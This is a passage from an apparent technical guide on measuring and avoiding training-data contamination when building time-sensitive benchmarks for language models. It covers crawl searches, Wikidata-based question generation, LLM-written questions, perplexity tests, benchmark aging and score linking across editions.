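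The result can depend heavily on which crawl the evaluator searches. The team's running bulletin, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, lists 0.7% of GSM8K's questions as dirty in one crawl from 2025, 74.2% in the next crawl it covers and 7.3% in the one after. One likely reason is that each crawl collects different pages. *Can Common Crawl reliably track persistent identifier (PID) use over time?* (Thompson and Tong, 2018) reports an overlap of about 7% between the addresses in the April 2014 and April 2017 crawls. A passage missing from one crawl may be in another, so it's worth searching several.

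### A reprint with a new date

Suppose a news agency sends out a feature on the history of the ferry *Maren Lisle* in April 2026, and several newspapers run it. On September 12, when the ferry makes its first crossing for Skarholm, the local paper reprints the feature with a new headline and a new 25-word opening. The visible date, structured data, address and feed all give September 12, and the Wayback Machine first captures the page on September 13. Every date is correct, so the page passes the date filter, and the evaluator writes a question about the shipyard that built the ferry.

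The evaluator then searches an index of the April crawl, which contains one of the earlier copies. The reprint is 300 words long. A 50-character piece covers about eight words, so a piece can start at any word except the last eight or so, which gives 292 pieces. The 25 pieces that start in the new opening aren't in the crawl, but the other 267 are. So η = 267/292, or about 91%, and the evaluator drops the page.

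Light editing can defeat this check. If the newspaper had changed one word in every eight, nearly every piece would contain a changed word and η would fall close to zero, although any reader would recognize the article. A full paraphrase or a translation would also go undetected. The search is also case-sensitive. Comparing five-word sequences works a little better because three of every eight would remain unchanged, perhaps enough to prompt the evaluator to compare the two articles by hand.

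False alarms are less common. Of the questions that Xu and colleagues flagged as dirty, 1% to about 3% were chance matches, mostly very short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched a line in an unrelated dialogue. Searching for whole paragraphs makes chance matches less likely.

Coverage is a bigger limitation. The bulletin's newest crawls are from the first half of 2025, so an evaluator testing models from 2026 would have to index later ones. Indexing each of the three crawls in Xu and colleagues' paper took 11 to 14 days on one large machine. Even with later crawls indexed, a search of Common Crawl can't rule out that a developer got the text from its own crawler or from private data.

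### What well-dated sources leave out

These checks favor news because news sites print dates, run feeds and attract archive crawlers. Manuals, reference works and personal pages often have no reliable date. Rejecting pages with conflicting dates also removes many regularly updated pages. *StreamingQA* and *RealTime QA* avoided much of the difficulty of dating pages by using only news sources.

A test built this way may mostly measure how well a model handles news. The answers tend to be names, places and numbers, and reporters usually put the main fact near the top of the article. A model could therefore score differently on such a test than on MMLU even if neither test is contaminated.

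The choice of sites strongly affects the material collected. A language model classed 60% of the German-language web pages in Idahl and colleagues' university crawls as academic research, compared with 3% in the German part of FineWeb2, a collection from broad web crawls. Marketing-heavy pages made up no more than 2% of the German pages in the university crawls, compared with 35% in FineWeb2.

Tempora's creators tried to correct for this with a balanced subset of 250 documents in eight categories, or about 31 per category. That is too few for comparing categories. If the evaluator asks one question per document and a model gets 70% right, the 95% margin of error for a single category is

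1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 31) ≈ 0.16

or 16 percentage points in either direction. Balancing the categories also can't restore the pages that the evaluator left out because they had no reliable date. When comparing new questions with old ones, the evaluator can at least draw both from the same sites, so that a change of source doesn't look like an effect of contamination.

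## Checking that the answer is new as well as the page

An entirely new article can still lead to a question that a model could have answered a year earlier. So after finding out when a page appeared, the evaluator also needs to find out when the answer first became public.

### How a new page can carry an old answer

Suppose that on September 12 Skarholm's newspaper prints a newly written report on the *Maren Lisle*'s first crossing instead of reprinting an old feature. The test's start date is still September 4. A search of older crawls, which would have found reprinted text, finds none of this article's sentences.

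A new page may still contain old answers. The background paragraphs mention that the ferry carries 40 cars and that a mainland yard built it in 2009. The reporter's wording is new, but the shipyard's website has given the same facts for years. The date of the crossing is also old, because the council announced it in August with the timetable. A model could guess who gave the speech at the ceremony, since it's usually the mayor, whose name was known before the page was published.

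He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, measured how common such old answers are in fact-checking. They collected 901 claims from fact-checks published between October and December 2025, and had six models write their own fact-check of each claim from memory. Another model extracted the separate pieces of evidence from each model's article and from the professional one. Software then found the best one-to-one pairing between the two sets and calculated

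*s* = total similarity of the pairs / pieces of evidence in the professional article

A claim counted as potentially contaminated if *s* was high on three measures of similarity. The share of such claims ranged from 17.1% for GPT-5.2 to 29.3% for Qwen3.5-122B, whose cutoff is unknown. These figures are rough because one of the three measures agreed with human judges on only 76% of a sample, and another on only 82%.

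Some of the claims repeated old facts. One, from Christmas Day 2025, was that an English town had canceled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. Scarborough did this in 2022. Other claims were new, but a model could settle them by combining old facts. The rumor that Barron Trump had announced a 2028 run for the Senate was new in November 2025, but he was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30.

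Waiting longer after the cutoff does little to reduce this contamination. GPT-4o mini's cutoff is October 2023, two years before the claims, yet 23.0% of the claims were potentially contaminated for it. That share is higher than for GPT-5.2, whose cutoff is August 2025.

When He and colleagues let the models search the web, all six were 5 to 11 percentage points more accurate on the potentially contaminated claims than on the rest. The difference was statistically significant for four of them. Prior knowledge probably helped, but well-documented facts are also easier to find by searching. Strict filtering also removes most of the claims, as only 154 of the 901 were clean for every model on every measure.

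A model can also get multiple-choice questions right by guessing. In *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) extended the RealTime QA news quizzes to September 2024 and gave them to GPT-4 Turbo without any articles. Even on news it hadn't seen, the model scored above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, probably because it could rule out some of them by common sense.

### Starting from facts that have changed

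An evaluator can search for older pages that would answer each question, as LiveBrowseComp does. *AntiLeakBench* starts from facts instead of articles. It takes them from Wikidata, a public database in which volunteers record facts as a subject, a relation and an object, often with start and end dates. An example is (Lionel Messi, member of sports team, Paris Saint-Germain). For a model with cutoff *t*₁ and a copy of Wikidata from day *t*₂, the procedure is as follows.

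1. Choose common relations, such as sports teams and public offices, and extract their claims.
2. Group the claims that have the same subject and relation, and sort each group by start date.
3. Find the object at the cutoff, then look for a claim that starts between *t*₁ and *t*₂ and has a different object.
4. Discard the claim if the object has changed and then changed back.
5. Go through the edit history of the relevant Wikipedia article for a version from after the claim's start date. Keep it if its summary names both the subject and the object.
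6. Put the subject into a fixed question template, and accept the object's name or any of its aliases as the answer.

If *o*ₖ is the object at the cutoff and *o*ⱼ is a later one with start date *s*ⱼ, steps 3 and 4 keep the later claim when

*t*₁ < *s*ⱼ < *t*₂ and *o*ⱼ ≠ *o*ₖ

Suppose a model has a cutoff of June 30, 2023, and Wikidata dates Messi's move to Inter Miami from July 15, when the club announced the signing. His team at the cutoff is Paris Saint-Germain. The next claim starts after the cutoff and names a different team, so the program keeps it. The program then finds a later version of Messi's Wikipedia article that describes him as an Inter Miami player, and generates the question "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?" Accepted answers include "Inter Miami" and "Inter Miami CF".

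The answer may not be new to this model, though. Messi said on June 7 that he would join Inter Miami, so the training data could include three weeks of news naming the club. A start date records when a fact took effect. People often announce transfers and appointments before then, and election winners usually take office some time after the vote. A 90-day margin would have excluded Messi's transfer, but some appointments are public more than 90 days before they take effect.

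The rule against reversions also has a gap. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the program compares the new object only with the one at the cutoff. If Messi had gone back to Barcelona, where he played until 2021, the program would have kept the claim, and a model that repeated older articles would have been right. A stricter program would reject any object that appears earlier in the group.

Wu and colleagues also build harder questions by linking a changed fact to others. For example, answering who coaches Messi's team requires two facts: that he transferred, and that Gerardo Martino coaches his new team. But some of these linked questions can be answered without the new fact. One is about the nationality of the head coach of American football player Marquez Valdes-Scantling's team. The answer is the United States, as it is for nearly every head coach in his league, so a model can get it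 right without information about which team he plays for.

Three graduate students checked 200 of the questions and judged about 97% of the answers correct. They assessed whether the article supported each answer but did not check whether the answer was already public before the cutoff.

### Results for 12 models

Wu and colleagues tested five older models on changes from 2022 and seven newer ones on changes from May 2023 to July 2024. They always gave the models the relevant Wikipedia text. In the table, the first three columns of results give the percentage of written answers that exactly matched an accepted answer. The last column gives the percentage of four-option multiple-choice questions answered correctly with one article supplied.

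| Model | Listed cutoff | One article | Seven unrelated articles added | Linked facts | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Sept. 2022 | 40.6 | 9.4 | 33.6 | 41.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | Sept. 2022 | 42.7 | 7.0 | 13.3 | 82.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 2022 (estimate) | 65.4 | 7.3 | 21.4 | 81.8 |
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B | Sept. 2022 | 66.8 | 15.3 | 26.0 | 80.1 |
| LongChat-v1.5-7B | Sept. 2022 | 75.5 | 37.0 | 38.8 | 79.6 |
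| Llama-3.1-8B | Dec. 2023 | 19.2 | 14.2 | 24.4 | 86.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Oct. 2023 | 69.0 | 15.2 | 45.4 | 87.4 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2023 (estimate) | 54.8 | 7.2 | 35.9 | 89.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Apr. 2024 | 82.7 | 51.8 | 57.7 | 88.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | June 2024 (estimate) | 85.0 | 55.4 | 82.7 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | Oct. 2023 | 78.5 | 79.2 | 68.8 | 93.2 |
| GPT-4o | Dec. 2023 | 81.2 | 84.8 | 71.5 | 92.8 |

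Unrelated articles greatly lower the scores of most of the open models, but not those of the two GPT-4o models. Exact matching also penalizes wordy answers. Llama-3.1-8B scores 19.2 on exact matching but 66.2 on a measure that gives partial credit for shared words.

These averages combine questions from before and after each cutoff, so they don't show whether contamination raised the scores. To check this, Wu and colleagues plotted the one-article results by the date of the change. Most models did worse on changes that came after their cutoff. GPT-4o mini's results, for instance, were steady until October 2023 and then declined. Some models' results declined before their cutoff, probably because their training data contained little about the last months before it. In the multiple-choice version, Mistral-Nemo's share of correct choices fell from 91.0% to 85.5% as the changes became more recent,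 while its share of outdated choices, such as Messi's old club, rose from 6.4% to 13.3%.

This is a small effect for the number of questions. There were 819 single-fact questions in five time intervals, or about 164 per interval if they were evenly spread. When two intervals of that size are compared, the 95% margin of error for the fall in correct choices is

1.96 × √(0.910 × 0.090 / 164 + 0.855 × 0.145 / 164) ≈ 0.07

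or 7 percentage points, more than the 5.5-point fall. The rise in outdated choices, 6.9 points, is slightly larger than its own margin of 6.4.

### Lost memory or conflicting memory

Wu and colleagues conclude that memorized answers inflated the scores on the older questions. But outdated memories could have lowered the scores on the newer questions, even if memorization didn't help with the older ones. Although the models always had an article that stated the correct answer, they may also have remembered an outdated answer to a newer question, because the algorithm keeps only facts that have changed. A model may therefore have chosen the old club because its memory conflicted with the article.

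The increase in outdated choices fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the old answer was sometimes the only plausible wrong option. In the printed Messi example, the alternatives to Inter Miami are Paris Saint-Germain, "Unknown" and Prime Minister of Romania. Even a model with no memory of Messi's career might misread the article and pick Paris Saint-Germain, especially if the article also mentions his former clubs.

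A better test would include new facts that have no older version. *EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compared copies of Wikidata and Wikipedia from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024, and sorted facts into unchanged, changed and entirely new. It then gave two small models a sentence containing the answer to each question.

| Model | Unchanged facts | Wholly new facts | Changed facts | Changed facts, outdated answers also accepted |
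|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.87 | 83.52 | 75.24 | 83.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.68 | 82.64 | 77.56 | 83.99 |

The difference between unchanged and wholly new facts is a rough measure of how much memory helps. The further drop on changed facts is a rough measure of how much an outdated memory hurts. For Llama,

86.87 − 75.24 = (86.87 − 83.52) + (83.52 − 75.24) = 3.35 + 8.28

About 70% of the total drop may come from conflict, or about half for Mistral. However, the questions in the three groups also differ in other ways. For example, the changed facts concern more widely read Wikipedia pages. Even so, the results suggest that a benchmark made only of changed facts can considerably overstate the benefit of memorization.

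Models don't usually ignore a page just because they remember something else. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) gave models real documents that contradicted their wrong remembered answers. Three open models kept the wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. They kept it more often when it also appeared in the document, as it often does in articles about people who have changed teams or jobs.

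Newer models can rely heavily on memory when it conflicts with the page. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models passages containing false answers to questions about news events and told them to use both the passage and their own knowledge. GPT-5.1 gave the false answer for 42.7% of events from before its cutoff and 92.0% of later ones. Memory helped the model reject false answers here, but outdated memory could also make it reject true ones. The result also depended on the instructions. When Lai and Huang told GPT-5.1 to check the passage's reliability and then answer only from the passage, it gave the false answer for 74.8% of the pre-cutoff events, up from 42.7%.

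With true passages, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% on the older events to 86.9% on the newer ones, while DeepSeek-V3's rose from 77.4% to 82.7%. Without a passage, GPT-5.1 could answer about 78% of the older questions and DeepSeek-V3 about 41%, so losing the help of memory on newer questions could lower GPT-5.1's accuracy more. Many of these questions ask about a single event, such as whom Biden nominated for a post in December 2020, so outdated answers are less likely to explain GPT-5.1's fall than in *AntiLeakBench*. However, the newer questions may simply have been harder.

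To separate the two explanations, an evaluator can first ask each model the questions closed-book and record whether it gives the new answer, the old answer or neither. Wu and colleagues report no closed-book results, but *BlindToChange* (2026) filters its questions for each model based on that model's existing knowledge. Its questions are about deaths and changes of office from February to June 2026.

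### How strict is "strictly contamination-free"?

Wu and colleagues call their questions "strictly contamination-free", but this depends on the listed cutoffs, and three of the 12 are estimates. Llama 2's cutoff is listed as September 2022, but its training included data from July 2023, which is later than all the 2022 changes in its test. Vicuna and LongChat have the same problem because they are fine-tuned versions of Llama 2.

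It would be safer to count only changes made after a model's release, but few of the questions would qualify. The five older models came out between July and September 2023, at least six months after the last change in their test. The seven newer ones came out between May and August 2024, and their test ends on August 1. The falling scores suggest that the models may still have known little about the later changes, but the dates alone don't guarantee it.

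The Wikipedia articles aren't wholly new either. A version from after the cutoff may differ from the one in the training data by only a few sentences.

### Invented and unpublished documents

Evaluators can avoid testing old facts by using invented ones. For *REPLIQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) commissioned 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each on imaginary people, places and events. Other workers wrote five questions per document after reading only a summary, so about a fifth of the questions have no answer in the document. The model is supposed to recognize that these questions can't be answered from the document.

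Monteiro and colleagues measured recall, the share of the expected answer's words that appear in the model's reply. Without documents, GPT-4o scored 8.6% on the answerable questions and 93.0% on TriviaQA, a quiz about real facts. However, questions about invented documents can still have ordinary answers. One question asks what the Banshee is an omen of. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the expected answer, death, without the document because the Banshee is a spirit with the same role in real Irish folklore.

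The team also kept four of the collection's five parts unpublished at first and scheduled their release in stages, ending in June 2025. They divided the documents at random within each topic, so a model that has trained on none of the parts should do about equally well on all of them. They define

leakage gap = score on the first part − score on the latest part

A clearly positive gap suggests that the model trained on the first part but not the latest. The measure is less useful for models from 2026, which may have trained on all five parts. Documents kept off the web can still leak. Monteiro and colleagues consider the first part potentially leaked as of May 2024, before they published it, because they had sent it to commercial models for testing.

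Glockner and colleagues had GPT-4o invent the news for their collection, which has 15 storylines of ten events each and 1,800 articles. They compared the invented names with Wikipedia to avoid well-known real ones. To keep the plots from following real events, they had GPT-4o propose several incompatible continuations after each event and picked one at random.

Even this didn't prevent guessing. Without the articles, GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 24.4% of four-option questions about time spans, close to chance, but 53.6% of the questions that linked two facts. Glockner and colleagues found no obvious clues in the questions. They suggest that GPT-4 Turbo could predict some of the answers because a similar model had written them.

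Invented documents are less realistic than news. In *REPLIQA*, about 130 documents contain unfilled placeholders such as "[Your Company]", and 25 end with a note that the writer omitted the conclusion on request. Some of the hired writers had probably used a language model, although their instructions forbade it. The real web doesn't cover invented events, so they can't be used to test whether a model can find a fact there or choose between conflicting reports. Because the model has learned nothing about the people involved, such tests isolate reading ability better, but they don't show how well the model replaces an outdated fact.

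### What a date restriction rules out

Even when both the event and the answer are new, the model may have trained on very similar questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by the remedies that fail to stop it, and lists "new item, old template" as the problem that post-cutoff questions do not prevent. *AntiLeakBench* is open to this problem because it reuses fixed templates.

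In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that differ from a test problem in wording but teach a model how to solve it. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these items.

The team then trained the model on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. When they mixed in reworded problems at the rate they estimated for real training data, about 4 in 10,000 items, scores on the half left out of training still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on the most similar texts that weren't reworded problems made almost no difference.

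These were programming and reasoning tasks, and the effect on factual questions may be smaller. Practice on old questions about player transfers can teach a model to answer with a club's short name, but it can't teach the model which club a player joined last month.

The table below assumes that the evaluator uses only pages published after the reported cutoff and makes no other checks.

| Influence on the score | Effect of the date restriction | Further check |
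|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the question and its new answer in the training data | Rules it out if the cutoff is correct | Use the release date as the limit |
| Paraphrase or translation of the same question and answer | Rules it out if the cutoff is correct | Use the release date as the limit |
| Old text reprinted on a new page | Makes it less likely | Search older crawls |
| Event announced before it happened | Makes it less likely | Look for the announcement and add a margin |
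| Old background fact in a new article | Leaves it untouched | Find out when the fact first became public |
| Answer that follows from several old facts | Leaves it untouched | Run a closed-book test |
| Good guess | Leaves it untouched | Ask for written answers and run a closed-book test |
| Training on closely similar questions about older events | Leaves it untouched | Vary the form of the questions |
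| Outdated memory that conflicts with the page | Makes it more likely | Compare changed facts with wholly new ones |
| Published answer found by searching during the test | Leaves it untouched | Inspect the search results |

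## Writing, checking and replacing the questions

Writing thousands of questions by hand every few weeks is slow and expensive, so evaluators usually have a language model write them. *LatestEval*, from 2023, is a useful early example because Li and colleagues described each step and had people check the results.

### From a week of texts to 6,899 questions

To decide what to ask, Li and colleagues sorted 1,000 questions that users had asked a chatbot about academic papers. In nearly half, users wanted an explanation, a detail or a comparison, and in about a quarter they wanted a summary. The researchers chose five kinds of question: the meaning of a term, the main point of the text, the purpose of something, an example of it, and what may happen next. They then built the test in four steps.

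1. Collect the texts. In the first week of July 2023, they gathered the opening sections of 2,150 papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post their work, along with 525 BBC articles and 951 manuals for programming projects on the site GitHub. They used 500 texts from each source.
2. Find the answers. Software searched for typical phrases, such as "because" and "aim to" for purposes, and GPT-4 extracted the answer from the sentences it found. Summaries came from ready-made ones, such as a paper's abstract.
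3. Write the questions. For most types, GPT-4 chose one of three to five templates and filled in the details.
4. Replace each sentence that contained an answer with a placeholder.

Suppose an article reports that Skarholm's council bought the *Maren Lisle* because the old ferry had failed its inspection. The placeholder might be "The council's reason for buying the ferry is explained here." A model asked for the reason might still work it out from a paragraph about canceled crossings.

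### Errors in generated questions

Li and colleagues hired five people to check 783 of the questions, with at least three judgments on each. They found three kinds of error.

- In 4.5% of cases, the recorded answer wasn't faithful to the text.
- In 5.7%, removing the answer had made the question unanswerable.
- In 2.1%, the answer appeared elsewhere in the text, so a model could still copy it.

About one in eight questions was faulty, assuming none had two of these errors. The first two kinds tend to lower a good model's score and the third raises it, so they partly cancel out in the average. About 11% of the GitHub answers were unfaithful, compared with 3% for the other two sources. All the unanswerable questions were about terms or purposes, and models sometimes answered them correctly anyway, for instance by guessing what a term meant.

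Unfaithful answers usually arose when GPT-4 added something from its own memory. One paper gave city mapping and forest management as uses for its technique, but GPT-4's answer listed urban planning, autonomous vehicles and environmental protection. Such additions are a particular problem for a test of new information, because anything GPT-4 already knew is older than the page, and the tested model may know it too.

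The extraction rules also affect which questions get asked. Questions about terms make up 48% of those from arXiv but 8% of those from the BBC, probably because journalists seldom write formal definitions. If an author gives a reason without using one of the listed phrases, it never becomes a question. To correct the overall mix, Li and colleagues drew the 3,000 questions for their experiments in the proportions they had found among real users.

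A third risk is that the same model writes the questions and judges the answers. If it misreads an article when writing the answer key, it may repeat the mistake when checking the key. GPT-4 helped write *LatestEval*, seems to have judged the answers, and got the best scores. It may well have been the best model, but a judge biased toward its own phrasing would have produced the same ranking.

Lai and Huang used Gemini 3 Flash both to write the passages in *FutureBench* and to judge the answers, so they had GPT-5.1 rejudge 200 answers. The two models agreed on 92% of them, which makes it less likely that the judgments reflect a quirk of one model. But both models can make the same mistake, so it's still worth having people check a sample against the articles.

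### Testing new texts with perplexity

Li and colleagues also tried to show that models hadn't memorized their texts. They used perplexity, the same measure Cheng and colleagues used to estimate cutoffs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and the simplest contamination test flags a text as training data when its perplexity is below some threshold. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) still includes this test among its baselines.

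Li and colleagues compared each benchmark's perplexity with that of two sets of Wikipedia text, rather than with a fixed threshold. The old set was a collection that developers often train on, and the new set was written after April 2023, when all five tested models were already out. Two older reading tests, BoolQ and QuAC, had perplexity close to that of the old text. A third, SQuAD 2.0, had perplexity close to that of the new text for small models but lower for larger ones. *LatestEval*'s perplexity was about as high as that of the new text, or higher, and Li and colleagues concluded that the models had no prior knowledge of it.

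But new text can have high perplexity for other reasons. It has new names, subjects and phrases, which are hard to predict even for a model trained on plenty of similar text. *LatestEval* also contains papers and software manuals, which differ from encyclopedia articles whatever their date. BoolQ's passages come from Wikipedia, so their perplexity may be low only because the models had trained on Wikipedia.

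Research on membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data, shows how strong this effect is. Researchers usually report the AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) applied a test equivalent to the perplexity threshold to Pythia, whose training data is public. For the largest model, the AUC was 0.516 when the outside texts were held-back Wikipedia passages from the same period as the training data, and 0.680 when they were articles from August 2023 onward. On average, the newer articles shared 13.9% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, compared with more than 30% for the held-back passages.

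Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of time in *LLM Dataset Inference*. They started with Wikipedia passages from before and after 2023, then replaced all the older ones with old Wikipedia text that Pythia had never trained on. They tested these with Min-K% Prob, a variant that scores only a text's least predictable tokens. The AUC was still 0.7 even though there was no training text left to detect, so the test was separating old text from new.

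Even a classifier that doesn't use a language model can tell older passages from newer ones. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a simple classifier on word counts from the kind of Wikipedia data that Maini and colleagues started with. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it identified 94.7% of the older passages, while the best published test that used a language model identified 43.2%. Wording can change detectably in just one month. Papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label used for submissions to a certain conference.

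The obvious remedy is to compare texts of the same age and type. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) did this with statements and minutes from the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. They first searched the training data of the open model OLMo 2 to see which of these documents it contained. Among documents of the same year and type, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.54, not significantly better than chance.

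High perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a text is absent from the training data. This hardly matters for *LatestEval*, because its texts are newer than the models in the perplexity test, so those models can't have memorized the passages. But an evaluator who doubts a model's cutoff date can't use perplexity to check it, since a July article might have high perplexity either because the model never saw it or because its subject is new.

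### A new test every day

In *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) automated the whole process so that anyone can produce a new test at any time. Their software collects the past day's articles from 29 news outlets. GPT-4.1 writes five multiple-choice questions about each article, then checks each question and discards the unclear ones. A day's test has about 2,000 questions. The one for March 22, 2025, had 2,350 and cost $4.21.

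GPT-4.1 writes different questions each time, so every test has a signature that records the model version, settings, creation time and a random code. Anyone reporting a score should give the signature and share the questions. Otherwise two groups could report scores for the same day from different tests, or a developer could generate ten tests and publish the best result.

The automatic check covers only clarity. GPT-4.1 checks that the question doesn't refer to "the article", that its dates are clear and that it names people and events properly. It doesn't see the article, so it can't compare the answer with the source, and its instructions don't cover whether the answer is new. When four students reviewed 200 questions from another day, 92% passed for clarity, but only 66% passed when the answer also had to be new. The second figure is rough, since one student rejected 4 of 60 questions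 as old and another rejected 26. But some answers are clearly old, such as 1957, the answer to a sample question from Li, Xu and colleagues about the year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed.

Their closed-book results point the same way. GPT-4o scored 60% on the March 22 test, more than a year after its training data ended. If it knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed at random among four options for the rest, then

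*k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.60

which gives *k* ≈ 0.47. Some of this probably comes from ruling out unlikely options, but a test on which an old model does this well without any news isn't purely a test of new information.

Li, Xu and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four Qwen2.5 models, with MMLU-Pro for comparison.

| Parameters | Question alone | With the article | MMLU-Pro |
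|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 28.2 | 55.2 | 15.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 41.7 | 90.6 | 32.4 |
| 7 billion | 50.0 | 95.2 | 56.3 |
| 72 billion | 56.3 | 96.5 | 71.1 |

The 72-billion-parameter model leads the 1.5-billion one by 39 points on MMLU-Pro, by 15 on the news questions without the article, and by only 6 with it. Results were similar when the models got articles from a search of the day's news. With the top three results from BM25, a standard method that ranks articles by the words they share with the question, even the 1.5-billion model scored above 90%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 30.9% to 93.5%. Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that for recent facts, good retrieval can often make up for a small model.

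These questions are easy to answer from the article, and the article is easy to find. The answer is a name, date or number taken word for word from the article, and most models with 3 billion parameters or more score above 90% once they have the article, which leaves little room for a larger model to do better. The searched collection always contains the article behind the question, and questions written from an article tend to repeat its distinctive words, which helps BM25 find it. The gap between smaller and larger models might stay wider if the evaluator removed the sentences containing the answer, as in *LatestEval*.

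### How a test ages

A test starts to go out of date as soon as it is published, because later models may train on it or on the articles its questions are based on. Even the newest questions in *FutureBench*, about events in April 2026, are already too old to test Claude Fable 5.1.

The answers also change. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, picked out the questions with changeable answers in five popular benchmarks and searched the web for the current answers. One benchmark from 2023 still gave China as the most populous country, although India has since overtaken it. They calculated

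drift = questions whose recorded answer differs from the current one / all time-sensitive questions

By July 2025, drift ranged from 24% for Natural Questions to 64% for BoolQ. The benchmarks marked GPT-4o mini wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark. For the older Llama 2, the range was 9% to 15%, as expected for a model whose knowledge is more out of date.

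These figures are probably too high. When people reviewed a sample of the retrieved answers, they found about 10% wrong, and most wrong answers would count as drift. It's especially hard to believe that 64% of BoolQ's answers reversed in six years, because its questions are yes-or-no and even random answers would show a drift of only about 50%. But even if errors account for ten points of the Natural Questions figure, about one in seven of its time-sensitive answers was out of date.

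Supplying an old passage makes this worse, because models tend to follow it. Without BoolQ's passages, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the current answers slightly more often than with the benchmark's. When given the passages, it agreed with the benchmark's answers 12 percentage points more often than with the current ones.

Some answers stay correct for only hours. *LiveSearch* (2026) asked the same 109 financial questions on three consecutive days in September 2026, and the correct answer changed at least once for 76 of them. A question such as "What is the company's share price?" needs a date in its wording or an answer key that updates itself.

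A test can also become too easy. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, used questions selected so that the models available in August 2026 would score between about 47% and 75%. By mid-October, 22 of the 108 models on its public leaderboard were above that range, and the best scored 91.6%. Its scores could no longer be interpreted as intended, but the test still ranked models well, so it didn't need replacing yet.

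How often to replace questions depends on which kind of aging matters most. Li, Xu and colleagues compared the schedules of several tests, including LiveBench, which measures reasoning, and Daily Oracle and FutureX, which measure how well models predict events.

| Test | New material | Size |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingQA | none after release | 36,800 questions |
| RealTime QA | weekly | about 30 questions |
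| FreshQA | weekly, answers only | 600 questions |
| LiveBench | monthly | 40–100 questions per task |
| Daily Oracle | daily | about 17 questions |
| FutureX | daily and weekly | 500 events |
| OKBench | on demand | about 2,000 questions |

Benchmarks don't always follow their official schedules, as *RealTime QA* shows. Small editions also give imprecise scores. For a model that gets half the answers right, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points with 30 questions and about 2 with 2,000. The true margin for *OKBench* is somewhat larger, because questions about the same article aren't independent.

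### Comparing scores from different editions

If a model scores 70% on the September edition of a test and its successor scores 74% in December, the successor may be better or the December questions may be easier. Even small changes to a test can shift scores. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the scores of 19 systems changed by up to 12 percentage points after the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, repaired faulty tasks. The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the two versions. Rankings within one edition are therefore safer to quote than changes in score between editions.

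*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that examiners link two versions of an exam through shared questions or shared test-takers. Shared questions are a poor choice here, because a newer model may have trained on them. The evaluator can instead run the same few reference models on every edition. Their parameters don't change, so if their scores fall, the new edition is probably harder.

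Suppose the reference models average 70% in September and 62% in December, and a new model scores 90% in December. Adding the 8-point difference gives 98%, which is too generous, because points are harder to gain near the top of the scale. The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, deals with this. It gives the probability that a model of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty *b* as

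p = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − θ))

which rearranges to

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − *b*

A harder edition therefore lowers every model's value of log(p / (1 − p)) by the same amount. For the reference models, the value falls by 0.36, from 0.85 to 0.49. The new model's 90% corresponds to 2.20, and adding 0.36 gives 2.56, or about 93% on the September scale. This is an approximation, because it treats all the questions in an edition as equally difficult and ignores lucky guesses. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses the same statistical model to estimate each question's difficulty from the answers of a fixed panel, so that new questions can be placed on the same scale.

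A handful of reference models is too few to show whether the adjustment is right for models of every strength. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the scores of six models on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. On the logarithmic scale above, the difference between a model's two scores was roughly the same for all six, but on the percentage scale the gaps between models were about 31% wider on MMLU-Pro. With only six models, even the constant difference on the logarithmic scale is uncertain. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretching of the scale would take 23 to 31 shared models, chosen to cover the whole range of scores.

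Reference models also have to remain available. Lai and Huang couldn't run Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their older questions because the service no longer offered it. Models with downloadable parameters avoid this problem.

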